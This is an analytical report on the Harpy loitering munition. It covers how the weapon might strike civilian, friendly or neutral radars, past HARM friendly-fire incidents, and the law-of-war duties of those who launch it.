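The Harpy could attack the wrong radar if it misidentifies a signal. A civilian radar may resemble an entry in the emitter library, the library may contain mistakes, or the seeker may follow a reflection or a decoy. The Harpy could also identify a radar correctly and still hit something its crew did not mean to attack. The radar might belong to an airport or a friendly army, stand on the roof of a school, or have changed hands since launch. A better seeker would prevent some misidentifications but not these attacks on correctly identified radars.

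### Civilian radars that resemble military ones

Civilian and military radars often do similar jobs, so governments let them share frequencies. In the United States, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) manages the federal government's use of the radio spectrum. The table draws on NTIA (2021), which covers 2.7 to 2.9 gigahertz, and NTIA's *2900-3100 MHz* (2014). Both also list rules for other bands.

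| Band (gigahertz) | Civilian radars | Military radars |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3–1.35 | Air traffic control | Various |
| 2.7–2.9 | Airport surveillance, weather | Military airport radars, tactical radars, some air defence radars |
| 2.9–3.1 | Ship navigation, some weather radars | Air search and surveillance radars, some of them transportable |
| 9.0–9.2 | Air traffic control | Various |
| 9.3–9.5 | Ship navigation | Various |

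These are American rules, but some come from international regulations, so other countries mix their radars in similar ways. If the published seeker figures are right, the original Harpy can receive every band in the table except the lowest, and the Harpy NG can receive them all.

A shared band is not enough for a match, because the library normally stores other features too. The next table compares the invented library entry from the earlier example with NTIA's figures for ship navigation radars.

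| Feature | Invented library entry | Ship navigation radars |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | 2.9–3.1 gigahertz | 3.02–3.08 gigahertz |
| Pulse width | 0.9–1.1 microseconds | 0.05–1.2 microseconds |
| Pulse interval | 980–1,020 microseconds | 250–2,667 microseconds |
| Time for one rotation | 4.5–5.5 seconds | 1–3 seconds |

A ship's radar could pass the first three tests, although not every model will combine those values, since longer pulses usually go with longer intervals. Only the rotation time would reliably rule it out, so the ship's radar is a match if the seeker selects a target before the beam sweeps past a second time. According to NTIA, there are more than 300,000 of these radars worldwide.

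Airport radars typically turn about once every five seconds, and many older ones send pulses of about one microsecond, so rotation and pulse width would not distinguish them from the invented entry. Their frequency would, because it lies just below 2.9 gigahertz. But if the hostile radar changed frequency to avoid jamming, whoever wrote the entry might have to extend its frequency range downwards to include the airport band.

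Weather radars should be easier to exclude. In clear weather, those in the American NEXRAD network turn about once every 75 seconds, which is far too slow for tracking aircraft. The seeker would again have to wait for the second sweep to measure the rotation rate.

The obvious safeguard is a narrower library entry that includes the radar's rotation time, but this would let some hostile radars escape, especially any that switched off before completing a second turn. A list of civilian signals to avoid would let fewer escape. Compiling one would require little spying, because the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, publishes the typical characteristics of airport, weather and ship radars. An enemy could try to imitate a listed signal, but a radar that behaved like a weather radar would be of little use to a missile battery. There is no public evidence that the Harpy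 measures rotation or carries such a list.

### The right type of radar in the wrong hands

Even a perfect library cannot distinguish civilian from military operators of the same radar model. According to NTIA, the US government, foreign governments and companies all use the AN/SPS-73, which searches the sea surface from ships or land. The Federal Aviation Administration operates airport surveillance radars at more than 250 airports, and the Defense Department has about 150 radars of the same family.

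Suppose an enemy of the United States loaded a library entry that described this whole family perfectly. If a munition was equally likely to receive any of the 400 radars,

250 / 400 = 63 per cent

of its correct matches would be with the civilian agency's radars. A more detailed entry might separate some of them, because some of the military radars hop between frequencies.

A radar's owner would not always indicate its purpose. The US weather service, the aviation authority and the military jointly run the NEXRAD weather radar network. The US Air Force also has radars operating between 2.9 and 3.1 gigahertz that warn pilots about migrating birds. A civilian airport radar can detect aircraft that do not identify themselves, and an air defence network could use that information. Whether such a radar is a legitimate target depends largely on how people use its data.

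The best protection is to leave shared models out of the library. Bode and Watts recommend that states limit autonomous weapons to "objects that are military objectives by nature". A library restricted to missile fire-control radars would come close to that standard, but the Harpy would then not attack the long-range search radars that missile crews use to learn where to look, so an attacker would need another way to deal with them. Customers can presumably choose such a library, but none has said that it does.

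The Harpy can also match a radar that belongs to a neutral or friendly force, as with the S-400 radars that India and China both own. Commanders can order their own radars to stay silent or move them out of reach, but because the Harpy can fly for nine hours, this could leave part of their own side without radar cover for that long. They cannot give orders to a neutral country's warship or border station, so the crew has to know where these are and keep the search area well away from them. No public account describes how Harpy users coordinate with their own air defences or with neutral states.

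### Mistakes in the library

*Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines*, a 2013 article about how engineers describe military robots, points out that the Harpy's ability to discriminate depends on how accurate its database is. An unchanged database can become less accurate because civilian radars change too.

Older American airport radars send short, powerful pulses. The ASR-11, a newer model, uses less power and compensates by spending about 100 times as much time transmitting, according to NTIA. Many modern military radars also use long, low-power pulses. If a radar library's compilers had relied on pulse length to distinguish civilian radars from military ones, its entries would have become less reliable as airports bought new equipment.

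A simpler error could also lead the Harpy to attack the wrong radar. A crew could load the library for another region, or somebody could enter a wrong value when preparing the library. The simulator test before launch would miss the mistake if the simulator's signals came from the same faulty data.

The remedy is to update the library often and have someone who did not prepare it check it against fresh recordings. Unlike most of the other safeguards, this also makes the weapon more effective, because it finds more of the right radars when the library is accurate. The work requires money, reconnaissance flights and time, and the crew may not have enough time if it has to launch at once. Defense Update mentions no independent check of the library.

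### Reflections, decoys and distant transmitters

The seeker steers towards the place a signal seems to come from. If a hill blocks the direct path from a radar and the radar's beam bounces off a large metal-clad building, the building can seem to be the source.

This error will often correct itself. A reflected pulse arrives one microsecond late for every extra 300 metres it travels, so if the direct pulse also reaches the seeker, a processor can discard the later copy. A munition flying high will usually have a direct view of the radar before it dives. IAI has not said how the Harpy handles reflections, but designers of radio receivers have long known about the problem.

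A decoy is more dangerous because its makers design it to match the Harpy's library of radar signals. Attacking a decoy in an empty field only wastes a munition, but attacking one at the edge of a village could bring a warhead down near civilians. A camera could expose many decoys, but the standard Harpy does not have one. More detailed signal analysis might also help, though it would take time and could cause the munition to reject real radars.

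Radar beacons called racons could accidentally imitate a hostile radar. They mark hazards and oil platforms at sea, and they reply to a ship's radar on that radar's own frequency. If a hostile warship's radar triggered one, the reply would match the warship's frequency. But racon replies are coded and usually much longer than radar pulses, so the Harpy should mistake one for the warship's radar only if its library of target signals is crude.

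The Harpy might also attack a matching radar outside the search area. Its radio horizon from 15,000 feet is about 280 kilometres away, and no public source shows that it checks a radar's position. Ignoring weak signals would not be enough to prevent this, because a powerful radar far away can produce as strong a signal as a weaker one nearby. A NEXRAD weather radar transmits one megawatt at its peak, and its antenna concentrates this into a beam as strong as if 32 gigawatts were radiated equally in all directions. The equivalent figure for a powerful ship's radar is about 47 megawatts. The weather radar's beam is nearly 700 times as strong, so its signal from 130 kilometres away would be about as strong as the ship's from five kilometres.

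To be certain that the Harpy would not attack a radar outside the 50-kilometre square in the earlier example, the crew would need to know about every matching radar within 280 kilometres of the square. That is an area of about 305,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Italy. Hills and weak signals would reduce the area actually at risk, but the crew may not know by how much.

A smaller search area would put fewer unintended radars at risk, but it might not contain the target. If intelligence officers know only that a battery is somewhere in the 50-kilometre square, a square ten kilometres on each side would have a one in 25 chance of containing it. If the munition attacks radars outside the smaller square, it may still find the battery, but the smaller square then gives everyone else much less protection. Software could enforce the boundary by locating each radar before an attack, but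 the munition would then miss some radars that transmit only briefly.

### What stands around the radar

Even when the Harpy finds the radar its crew wanted, it receives no information about what is next to the radar. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, the computer scientist Noel Sharkey (2012) used the Harpy as an example of a weapon with only a weak ability to discriminate. He wrote that it cannot tell whether a radar is on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school.

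This article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* seems to be the origin of an example that others have repeated, although Sharkey had written about the same general problem since 2008 and may have used the example earlier. *Wishful Mnemonics* has nearly the same passage and adds a hospital. ICIP's *Losing control of our humanity* makes the more general point that users of such munitions assume a radar signal comes from an anti-aircraft installation, but the signal alone does not show that the target is legitimate.

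Sharkey writes that the Harpy checks its database and attacks any radar not listed as friendly, which would include any unlisted airport or ship radar. Defense Update instead describes a library of hostile radars, which would mean the Harpy ignores radars that match no entry. Defense Update's version is more plausible, because a munition that attacked every unfamiliar radar could be wasted on a fishing boat. Sharkey's criticism applies either way, since both kinds of library identify a radar's signal and not the building it stands on.

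Defenders of the Harpy can reply that a radar's signal often reveals enough about the target and its surroundings. A radar that guides missiles has a distinctive signal, because airports and ships don't need to guide missiles. Its battery also needs open ground, a clear view of the sky and room for launchers, so it often stands apart from civilians. Anyone who detects such a radar can therefore make a reasonable guess about what is near it.

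ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014) records a more general form of this reply from a meeting of experts in Geneva. Some participants argued that weapons that select their own targets can comply with the law when they perform simple tasks in predictable environments. Others answered that it would be difficult to ensure that armed forces used them only under those conditions. The ICRC noted that existing weapons of this kind mostly operated from fixed positions in simple, unpopulated surroundings and attacked military objects. The Harpy also attacks military objects, but it can fly hundreds of kilometres from its crew.

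The guess about surroundings can fail in a city such as Moscow. AFP's *Kremlin keeps mum on missile systems seen on Moscow rooftops* (January 2023) reported that images appeared to show a Pantsir air defence system, which carries its own radars, guns and missiles, on top of Russia's defence ministry. TWZ's *Pantsir Air Defense Systems Appear On Moscow Rooftops* identified what looked like another on a building that Google Maps linked to the Ministry of Education. A woman quoted in The Moscow Times' *Fear and Frustration in Moscow as Air Defense Systems Deployed* (2024) saw an air defence system on a nearby building from her balcony.

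A munition that matched one of these radars would have identified the signal correctly, then detonated a warhead of at least 15 kilograms above an occupied building and within range of neighbouring buildings. This is close to the situation Sharkey described 11 years earlier, although an education ministry is not a school and a map label is weak evidence of who uses a building.

The reply therefore deals better with the risk of attacking the wrong signal than with the risk to whatever surrounds the radar. It holds best when the library contains only fire-control radars and the search area is desert, open sea or thinly populated country. It is weaker for search radars, which are more like civilian radars. It fails in a defended city, however distinctive the signal, because countries place air defences near what they most want to protect, such as capitals, ports and power stations. IAI sells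 the Harpy for use when the radars' exact locations are unknown, so the crew may not know which of these situations the munition will meet.

Bode and Watts recommend against any use in populated areas of loitering munitions that select their own targets. A Harpy crew could follow that rule by excluding towns from the search area, though it is uncertain whether the munition would keep to the boundary. Other weapons, some with much larger warheads, would then be left to attack the air defences of cities.

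The Mini Harpy's camera and optional operator would address the problem more directly, and IAI says that this version can abort an attack and try again. However, it has a shorter range, less endurance and a lighter warhead. In its 2016 announcement of the Harpy NG, IAI said that the Green Dragon, a small munition with an operator, had an abort function to prevent "unnecessary collateral damage or mistaken targeting", but mentioned no such function for the NG.

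### Changes after launch

A plan that was sound at launch can also become wrong before impact. During a long patrol, displaced families might set up camp beside a battery, or a relief agency might take over an airfield and its radar, without any change in the radar's signal.

A shorter patrol reduces this risk, and its cost is easy to calculate. In the earlier example, a battery of 36 Harpy NGs could keep one munition over an area 200 kilometres away for 264 hours by sending them one after another. If the crew limited each patrol to two hours, the same battery would last

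36 × 2 = 72 hours.

The information on board would be at most three hours and 40 minutes old when a patrol ended, instead of nine hours. The crew could also check the latest intelligence before each launch and stop launching if something had changed. However, the commander would lose nearly three quarters of the coverage, or need almost four times as many munitions to maintain it.

It is unknown whether any Harpy user has shortened a patrol to protect civilians. The standard Harpy is not known to have a data link, which would let the crew react during the flight without shortening the patrol. But an enemy can jam a link, and the munition's transmissions could reveal its position.

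### What happens when a civilian radar is lost

The explosion may kill people near the radar, and losing the radar can endanger people much farther away. NTIA calls airport surveillance radar a mainstay of air traffic management around major airports and says no feasible technology could replace the radars in the band it uses.

Aircraft already in the air would not lose their own navigation. Their controllers would have more trouble keeping them apart. Near an airport, controllers with radar commonly allow three nautical miles between aircraft. Without it, they may have to rely on pilots' position reports and leave gaps of around ten minutes. At 250 knots, that is

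250 × 10/60 = 42 nautical miles.

If a Harpy destroyed an airport's main radar, the airport could handle far fewer arrivals, and some flights would have to divert. Many airports also have a second radar that identifies aircraft by triggering a reply from their transponders, but its antenna often sits on top of the main one, so one warhead could destroy both. Overlapping radars elsewhere or position signals from the aircraft may fill part of the gap. Few flights would be at risk if the authorities had already closed the airspace because of the war, but the danger would be greater if the munition hit a radar across a border, where airliners were still flying.

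Losing a weather radar would endanger people more slowly. Each NEXRAD site detects severe weather out to about 200 kilometres, and forecasters use it to warn of tornadoes and flash floods. Neighbouring radars may cover some of the same area, but a country with few radars could lose warnings for a whole region.

A ship's navigation radar antenna usually stands above or near the bridge, so a Harpy exploding over it could injure the officers steering the ship. Even if the ship stays under control, its crew would have to avoid collisions without that radar. Many ships broadcast their positions by radio, but icebergs, wrecks and floating debris do not, and in fog the crew may have no way to detect them without radar. Large ships normally carry a second radar, but its antenna may be on the same mast, so the explosion could damage both.

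Warnings to aviation and shipping could reduce these dangers. Airlines could avoid the area, controllers could prepare to work without radar, and ships could change course. A warning would not protect an airport radar that keeps transmitting, and advising ships to switch off their radars would put them at risk of collision. A warning would also alert the enemy, whose radar crews might stop transmitting. The attacker might accept that if the aim was only to get aircraft past the radars, but it would be a serious drawback if the aim was to destroy them. A warning that covered a wide area and gave no reason would reveal less. No public source describes a Harpy user issuing one.

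## What have anti-radiation weapons hit by mistake?

The best-documented mistakes involve the American HARM missile. HARMs have killed a US Marine at his own unit's radar, wrecked a house in Bulgaria and damaged an American Patriot battery. A limited search found no documented case of a Harpy hitting any radar, whether the right one or the wrong one.

### The Harpy's own record

On its website, IAI calls the Harpy the "most operational" weapon of its type, but it does not publish the number of attacks, so outsiders cannot work out how often the munition has failed or hit the wrong target.

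Without that number, the absence of known mistakes is weak evidence of safety. Suppose 14 per cent of Harpy attacks hit an unintended radar. The chance of 20 attacks in a row without a mistake would still be

0.86²⁰ = 0.05,

or 5 per cent. Even a clean record over 20 attacks would therefore leave room for an error rate of about one in seven, and the Harpy's users may have made far fewer than 20 attacks in war.

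A mistake could also stay secret. The public would learn of one only if somebody established that the weapon was a Harpy and that its crew meant to hit something else, and was willing to say so. The attacker often cannot examine the site because it is in enemy territory. The defender can, but does not know what the crew intended and may not want to admit losing a radar. Israel's military censorship made disclosure even less likely before 2022.

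Confusion between the Harpy and the Harop makes press reports hard to use. EurAsian Times' *Israeli Harop Drone Makes "Spectacular" Combat Debut In South Asia* reports India's claim that the Harop crippled Pakistan's air defences in 2025. The article calls the Harop an "anti-radiation drone", but also says a person supervises it remotely and can abort its mission. If a news report said only that an Israeli anti-radiation drone had hit the wrong building, readers could not tell whether the mistake came from the seeker or an operator.

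Researchers have the same difficulty with loitering munitions in general. Bode and Watts studied their use in Libya, Nagorno-Karabakh and Ukraine and found that gaps in the public data fundamentally limited what they could learn about human control. HARM's record is easier to study because the United States has fired the missile in large numbers and disclosed some of the accidents.

### Four American missiles in the Gulf War

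*Who Goes There*, a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, reprints the Pentagon's August 1991 list of known friendly-fire incidents in that year's war against Iraq. Four of the incidents involved HARMs.

| Date in 1991 | What happened | Harm | Explanation in the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 February | A HARM hit a US ground radar | Two soldiers wounded | The missile did not properly acquire its target and locked on to the soldiers' radar |
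| 4 February | A HARM is suspected to have landed near the frigate USS Nicholas | Superficial damage | None |
| 23 February | A HARM hit a US Marine radar | One Marine killed, one wounded | None; the source of the missile was undetermined |
| 24 February | A HARM is suspected to have landed near the frigate USS Jarrett | None | None |

The clearest case is the one on 2 February, when the missile was fired by an F-4G Wild Weasel, an aircraft that specialised in attacking radars. OTA describes what is almost certainly the same incident, in which a missile lost track of an Iraqi radar and locked on to a nearby American one while trying to find its target again. The F-4G could measure both the direction and the distance of a radar, and Kopp (1998), in *Texas Instruments (Raytheon) AGM-88 HARM*, rates it as the most effective radar killer of the war. Its crew could therefore have chosen the right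 target and still hit the wrong one, because the missile changed targets after they fired.

If the intended radar stops transmitting, HARM is designed to look automatically for the target with the next-highest priority, a feature Kopp calls "flex logic". This keeps the missile from being wasted, but it also means the missile may attack a different radar from the one the pilot chose.

Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Friendly Fire* (1991) attributes all four incidents to this feature, saying that the missiles "evidently" switched to American radars on the way to Iraqi ones. That is plausible, but the evidence is much weaker for the other three. The Pentagon only suspected that HARMs had landed near the two ships. It did not know who had fired the missile on 23 February, so that missile's original target is hard to determine.

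That missile hit a Q-36, a radar that tracks incoming shells to locate the guns that fired them. The 11th Marines (1996), an artillery regiment, recorded the strike at 7:30 p.m. in a later declassified summary of events. The US Marine Corps' *With the I Marine Expeditionary Force in Desert Shield and Desert Storm* puts the strike at about 7 p.m. and says that an aircraft launched the missile. According to the Corps' *With the 1st Marine Division in Desert Shield and Desert Storm*, the HARM homed in on the radar's transmission, killed the radar's operator and destroyed the vehicle carrying the radar. Ammunition stored in the vehicle then exploded.

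The radar's battalion had moved into Kuwait that same day. Its advance parties crossed the border at 1 p.m., so the radar had probably been there for no more than six and a half hours. An American radar was now transmitting from territory that Iraq had held. The regiment's record shows how quickly the mix of radars in an area can change, though it does not establish that the move caused the strike.

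Afterwards, the 11th Marines reported efforts to identify the radar frequencies involved and prevent further attacks on friendly radars. The aim was probably to let aircrews or missile programmers avoid signals from American equipment. The suspected near miss on the Jarrett happened the next day, but the Pentagon's list does not link it to the same frequencies or error.

These accidents were a small share of all launches. Air & Space Forces Magazine says that US forces fired more than 1,000 HARMs, while Kopp puts the number at about 2,000. Four incidents would be at most

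4 / 1,000 = 0.4 per cent

of launches, or 0.2 per cent with the higher figure. But this is the rate of known incidents involving American forces, not the rate at which HARMs hit the wrong thing. A missile that switched from an Iraqi missile battery to an Iraqi airport radar would not appear in a list of friendly-fire incidents.

Demonstrating even this rate for the Harpy would take many attacks. If the true error rate were 0.4 per cent, the chance of seeing no errors would fall to 5 per cent only after about 750 attacks. That is more than seven times the number of Harpys South Korea bought.

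### A house in Sofia

On 28 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a HARM hit a house in a suburb of Sofia, the capital of neighbouring Bulgaria. CBS News' *Stray Missile Hits Sofia* reported that the missile wrecked the house but hurt nobody. The house was empty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NATO Plane Mistakenly Hits Bulgarian Suburb*.

NATO's spokesman, Jamie Shea, said that a Yugoslav radar had locked on to a NATO jet, which fired the missile in self-defence. The radar then stopped transmitting and the missile strayed across the border. This is consistent with Kopp's account that the versions of the missile then in service could not home accurately on a radar that had stopped transmitting, and often did not get close enough to damage it.

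The reported distances cast slight doubt on this account. CBS News puts the suburb 40 miles (64 kilometres) from the Yugoslav border, and the Los Angeles Times puts it 30 miles (48 kilometres) away. The Los Angeles Times gives the missile's range as 30 miles in its text, barely enough to reach Sofia from the border, but as 50 miles in a graphic. Kopp gives a range of 50 to 80 nautical miles (93 to 148 kilometres). With that range, a missile fired well inside Yugoslavia could easily have reached the suburb.

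Analysts who spoke to the Los Angeles Times speculated that the Yugoslav crew had provoked the shot on purpose and then switched off the radar so the missile would land in Bulgaria. The article gives no evidence for this, and the crew could have switched the radar off just to survive.

NATO commanders were still reviewing the incident when these reports appeared, so the explanation comes from the spokesman's statement rather than a published inquiry. In a parliamentary answer in June, the British government said that six missiles had fallen on Bulgaria during the conflict and that NATO had admitted five came from its aircraft in error, according to Hansard (1999), the official record of Parliament. The answer does not give the missile types, so it is unclear how many of the five were HARMs.

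Kopp describes a HARM upgrade, already in development, that would use satellite navigation to guide the missile to the radar's last known position after the signal stopped. This would make a stray missile less likely, but only if the aircraft had located the radar accurately before launch. Radar crews would also no longer be able to protect themselves by switching off.

### An American missile battery in Iraq

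On 24 March 2003, a US F-16 fired a HARM at an American Patriot air defence battery about 30 miles south of Najaf in Iraq. The battery's radar had locked on to the jet, according to AP. The missile damaged the radar but hurt nobody. In an AFP report carried by Dawn, *F-16 attacks Patriot radar* (2003), a US defence official explained that the radar stood some distance from the rest of the battery.

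The missile hit the radar the pilot had fired at, so the mistake came before launch. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, says the aircraft fired on a battery "believed to be an enemy surface-to-air missile system". Its public summary does not give the reason for this belief, and the full report is classified.

How this case compares with the Harpy depends on the missing explanation. If the jet's equipment labelled the Patriot's signal as an enemy radar's, a Harpy with a similar flaw in its emitter library could make the same mistake. But if the equipment identified the signal correctly, or displayed no clear identity, and the pilot fired because the radar had locked on to him, the error was his own judgement. A Harpy with an accurate library that did not include the Patriot would probably have ignored the signal.

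The board examined the incident together with two others in which Patriot batteries fired on coalition aircraft, killing three crew members. In one of those two cases, the Patriot system classified the aircraft as an incoming anti-radiation missile. The threat of such missiles can therefore lead air defence crews to fire on friendly aircraft by mistake.

The board's review of the three incidents found that the electronic system meant to distinguish friendly from enemy aircraft performed very poorly and that Patriot batteries had weak links to other units. The Patriot's operating procedures were largely automatic, and the army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended more operator involvement and control.

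The figures from the Patriot's war also give a real example of how rare errors can add up when genuine targets are scarce. Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Two mistaken attacks are only about one for every 20,000 sorties, but they make up

2 / (9 + 2) = 18 per cent

of these engagements. The Harpy looks for radars instead of aircraft, so neither percentage applies to it directly. But a Harpy searching for a few hostile radars among many other transmitters faces the same kind of imbalance.

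### What carries over to the Harpy

The HARM strike of 2 February 1991 most closely resembles what could go wrong with a Harpy. Both weapons home on radio signals and can search for another radar if the first goes silent. But the Harpy has hours rather than minutes to find the launching side's own radar, if that radar is in range and matches its target library.

A longer flight also makes it more likely that friendly forces will move into the search area after launch. Suppose a crew had launched a Harpy NG towards that part of Kuwait at 11 a.m. on 23 February, two hours before the Marines' advance parties crossed the border. With nine hours' endurance, it could still have been flying at 7:30 p.m. The crew might have known about the planned advance and avoided the area. But if the Marines had moved early, or the crew had not been told, nobody could have steered a munition without a data link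 away from the new American radar.

The regiment's remedy would also work less well for the Harpy. Once officers have identified the frequencies of friendly radars, aircrews can use that information on their next flight. A Harpy crew could correct the libraries of munitions still in their canisters, but not of those already in the air. The best option would then be to warn the friendly radar's crew to switch off, since the Harpy is supposed to break off its attack when the signal stops. The Harpy approaches slowly, so there could be enough time to do this, whereas a HARM arrives within minutes.

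A Harpy is less likely to cause an accident the way the HARM did in Sofia. A HARM that loses its signal keeps flying at high speed until it hits something, while a Harpy, according to published descriptions, would return to its patrol. This should prevent it from crashing far beyond the target just because a crew switched off a radar. It could still cross a border to attack a matching radar, unless its software rejects targets outside the search area.

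Both sides of the argument over human control can use the Patriot case. A person chose that target, so human control did not prevent the mistake. Defenders of the Harpy can add that it carries no crew and never has to fire in self-defence. Critics can reply that the pilot had to decide quickly because a radar had locked on to his aircraft, while the operator of an uncrewed weapon with a camera would be under less pressure and could look at the target first. That reply supports weapons like the Harop more than it supports firing missiles from crewed aircraft.

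None of these cases involved a HARM hitting a civilian radar. Such mistakes may be rare because many civilian radars do not resemble the ones that pilots attack. The missile itself does not prevent them, however, since Kopp notes that users can program HARM to attack air traffic control and weather radars. Strikes on civilian radars may also be less likely to become public. The victims in Iraq and Kuwait were the attacker's own troops, and Bulgaria was a friendly country whose officials could examine the wreckage and demand an explanation. An enemy's airport authority would have had much more difficulty getting one.

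## What does the law of war require of those who launch it?

The law of war places duties on the people who buy the Harpy, plan its missions and launch it, though it neither mentions nor bans the munition. They may attack only military targets, must take care to spare civilians, and must not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm out of proportion to the attack's military value. Because the standard Harpy has no publicly known data link, they have to meet almost all of these duties before launch.

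Most of these duties appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. China and South Korea, which both own Harpys, have joined it. Israel, India, Turkey and the United States have not. However, many of the protocol's rules are also customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined the treaty. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013), in *Out of the Loop*, write that most of its rules on attacks are customary law. Israel's Supreme Court applied distinction and proportionality as customary law in a 2006 judgment on targeted killings.

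### The rules for an attack

The rule of distinction in Article 48 requires armed forces to direct their operations "only against military objectives". Article 52 defines these as objects that contribute effectively to military action "by their nature, location, purpose or use" and whose destruction would bring a definite military advantage. A missile battery's fire-control radar qualifies by its nature, and an airport radar can qualify by its use if it supplies data to an air defence network. The Harpy can at best recognise a radar's type, so people have to judge how the enemy uses each radar, and they can do that only for radars they know about.

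Under Article 52, an attacker who is unsure about an object that normally serves civilians must presume that it is civilian. Lawyers disagree about whether this presumption is customary law. Schmitt and Thurnher think the practical test is much the same either way, namely whether the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. They suggest that programmers could build a threshold of doubt into an autonomous weapon.

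The ranges of signal characteristics in the Harpy's emitter library probably serve as its threshold for attack. If someone sets them too wide, the munition may attack a radar that is far more likely to be harmless than a lawful target, when a reasonable person who knew the odds would hold fire.

The proportionality rule in Article 51 prohibits attacks whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The test depends on what the attacker could reasonably expect beforehand. Schmitt and Thurnher explain that if a commander reasonably expects five civilian deaths but fifteen occur, the attack was still proportionate as long as five would not have been excessive.

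The civilian harm and military advantage expected from an attack can both change during a Harpy's flight. Suppose a crew launches one to protect aircraft that will cross an area at 4 a.m. Destroying a radar before then could save an aircrew. By 9 a.m. the aircraft are home, the same radar matters less, and more civilians may be nearby. Schmitt and Thurnher suggest giving autonomous weapons a maximum level of civilian harm for each kind of target, but a standard Harpy could not apply such a limit because it cannot detect people. Its crew therefore has to weigh the harm against the advantage before launch, for every radar the Harpy might plausibly attack.

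Article 57 also requires attackers to do "everything feasible" to verify their targets, choose weapons and tactics that minimise civilian harm, and give a warning if circumstances permit. "Feasible" means practicable, taking military needs into account. For example, Schmitt and Thurnher think an attacker should first send a drone to narrow down the enemy's position, unless the drone would run too great a risk or is needed more elsewhere.

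They regard the choice of weapon as the key to the whole controversy. In their view, a commander may not use an autonomous weapon if a human-controlled one would cause less civilian harm, is just as likely to succeed and would not put its operator at significant risk. They do not discuss the Harpy, but the rule could affect users who also own the Harop. A crew that knows where a battery is and has a working data link to the Harop may have to use it instead of the Harpy. The Harpy is easier to justify when the crew does not know where the radar is or when the enemy is jamming the link.

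### An unlawful weapon or an unlawful launch?

Schmitt and Thurnher accuse critics of autonomous weapons of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves, which nobody may use anywhere, with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. For example, a rifle is a lawful weapon, but using it to shoot a prisoner is a crime.

Under Article 51, a weapon is unlawful in itself if it "cannot be directed at a specific military objective" or if its effects cannot be limited. This test is hard to fail. Iraq's Scud missiles were too inaccurate to hit a particular target in a city, and Schmitt and Thurnher consider Iraq's 1991 Scud attacks on cities undeniably unlawful. But Iraq could have lawfully fired the missiles at troops in open desert, so the missile itself was legal. By the same reasoning, even an autonomous weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is lawful if it is intended for use where there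 are no civilians, such as in a remote desert or in ocean far from shipping routes.

The Harpy would almost certainly not count as an indiscriminate weapon, since it homes accurately on a chosen type of signal and its small warhead has limited effects. But Schmitt and Thurnher say that if a weapon cannot distinguish civilians, its users must be able to restrict where it operates, and arguably for how long. The Harpy's fuel limits how far and how long it can fly, but those limits are far too loose. The crew can set a search area, but if the Harpy also attacks radars outside it, fewer places will be empty enough for a lawful launch.

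Schmitt and Thurnher wrote in 2013, more than twenty years after the Harpy's first test, that no fully autonomous weapon had gone beyond the design stage. They may have overlooked the Harpy or placed it in another category. Their description of semi-autonomous weapons includes those that engage "categories of targets" chosen by an operator, which could cover a munition with a list of radar types.

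Governments are supposed to determine whether a weapon itself is lawful before anyone fires it. Article 36 requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Schmitt and Thurnher think the duty to review a weapon before use is customary international law, although others dispute this. Reviewers must consider the weapon's intended use, but not every possible misuse.

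A buyer therefore has to do its own review rather than simply rely on Israel's. To do it well, its lawyers would need figures that IAI does not publish, such as how often the seeker matches harmless radars and what the weapon does at the edge of the search area. Schmitt and Thurnher add that any significant modification calls for a new review. The Harpy NG's wider frequency band would surely count, as would Palladyne's proposed data-sharing software. It is less clear whether a library update counts, because adding one more missile radar changes little, while adding a model that airports also use changes what the weapon attacks. None of the Harpy's users is known to have published a review.

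### Two launches of the same munition

The real doubt about the Harpy's legality lies in the second question, about a particular launch. The table compares two invented Harpy NG missions. In both, a drone found two hostile radars half an hour before launch. The last row uses the error rates from the earlier example, in which the seeker matches 95 per cent of hostile radars and 0.5 per cent of others.

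| | Desert launch | City launch |
|---|---|---|
| Search area | 20-km square, 100 km away | 50-km square with an airport and a port, 200 km away |
| Patrol | 1 hour at 1,000 metres | 6 hours at 15,000 feet |
| Farthest ground radar the seeker might receive | about 140 km | about 290 km |
| Other emitters within reach | 2 | 400 |
| Age of the drone's information when the patrol ends | 2 h 20 min | 8 h 10 min |
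| Share of matches that are wrong | 0.5% | 51% |

Before either launch, the commander needs to know which radars the library will accept and how closely they must match its entries. The commander also needs to know where similar civilian, friendly and neutral radars are, including those well outside the search area, and who is near the hostile ones. Finally, the commander needs to consider what might change before the patrol ends, such as troops moving or a ship arriving.

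In the desert, a commander could plausibly know all this, and the drone may have filmed the ground around both batteries. Over the city, the commander would have to account for hundreds of transmitters and for whatever is beside any radar that switches on during the morning.

Some of this knowledge lasts much longer than the rest. An airport will still be there tomorrow, a ship may leave within hours, and a family can walk up to an antenna in a minute. Suppose the chance that something important changes is 1 per cent an hour in the desert and 5 per cent an hour near the city. The chance that the commander's information is still right when the patrol ends is

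0.99^2.33 = 98 per cent

in the desert and

0.95^8.17 = 66 per cent

near the city. The rates are guesses, but they show how a busier place and a longer flight compound each other.

The desert launch is probably lawful. The munition is searching for two known military objects, there is little else to hit, and the commander has checked recently. The munition could still attack the wrong target if one of the two other emitters is an airfield radar that resembles a library entry, so the commander should find out what they are. A launch over the open sea could meet the same standard, but not near a shipping lane, where almost every large vessel carries a navigation radar.

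The city launch is probably unlawful as described. A commander who expects about half of the matches to be wrong has not done everything feasible to verify the target, and can hardly claim to be directing the attack at a military objective. If the munition's library listed only a very distinctive missile radar and the false-match rate fell to 1 in 21,000, only about 1 per cent of matches would be wrong. Distinction would then be much less of a problem, but the commander would still not know whether a correctly matched radar was on the roof of an occupied building. A launch might be defensible if the battery was about to shoot down many aircraft and no weapon with an operator could reach it. Even then, the commander would need a strong reason to let the munition search for six hours.

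### The duty to cancel

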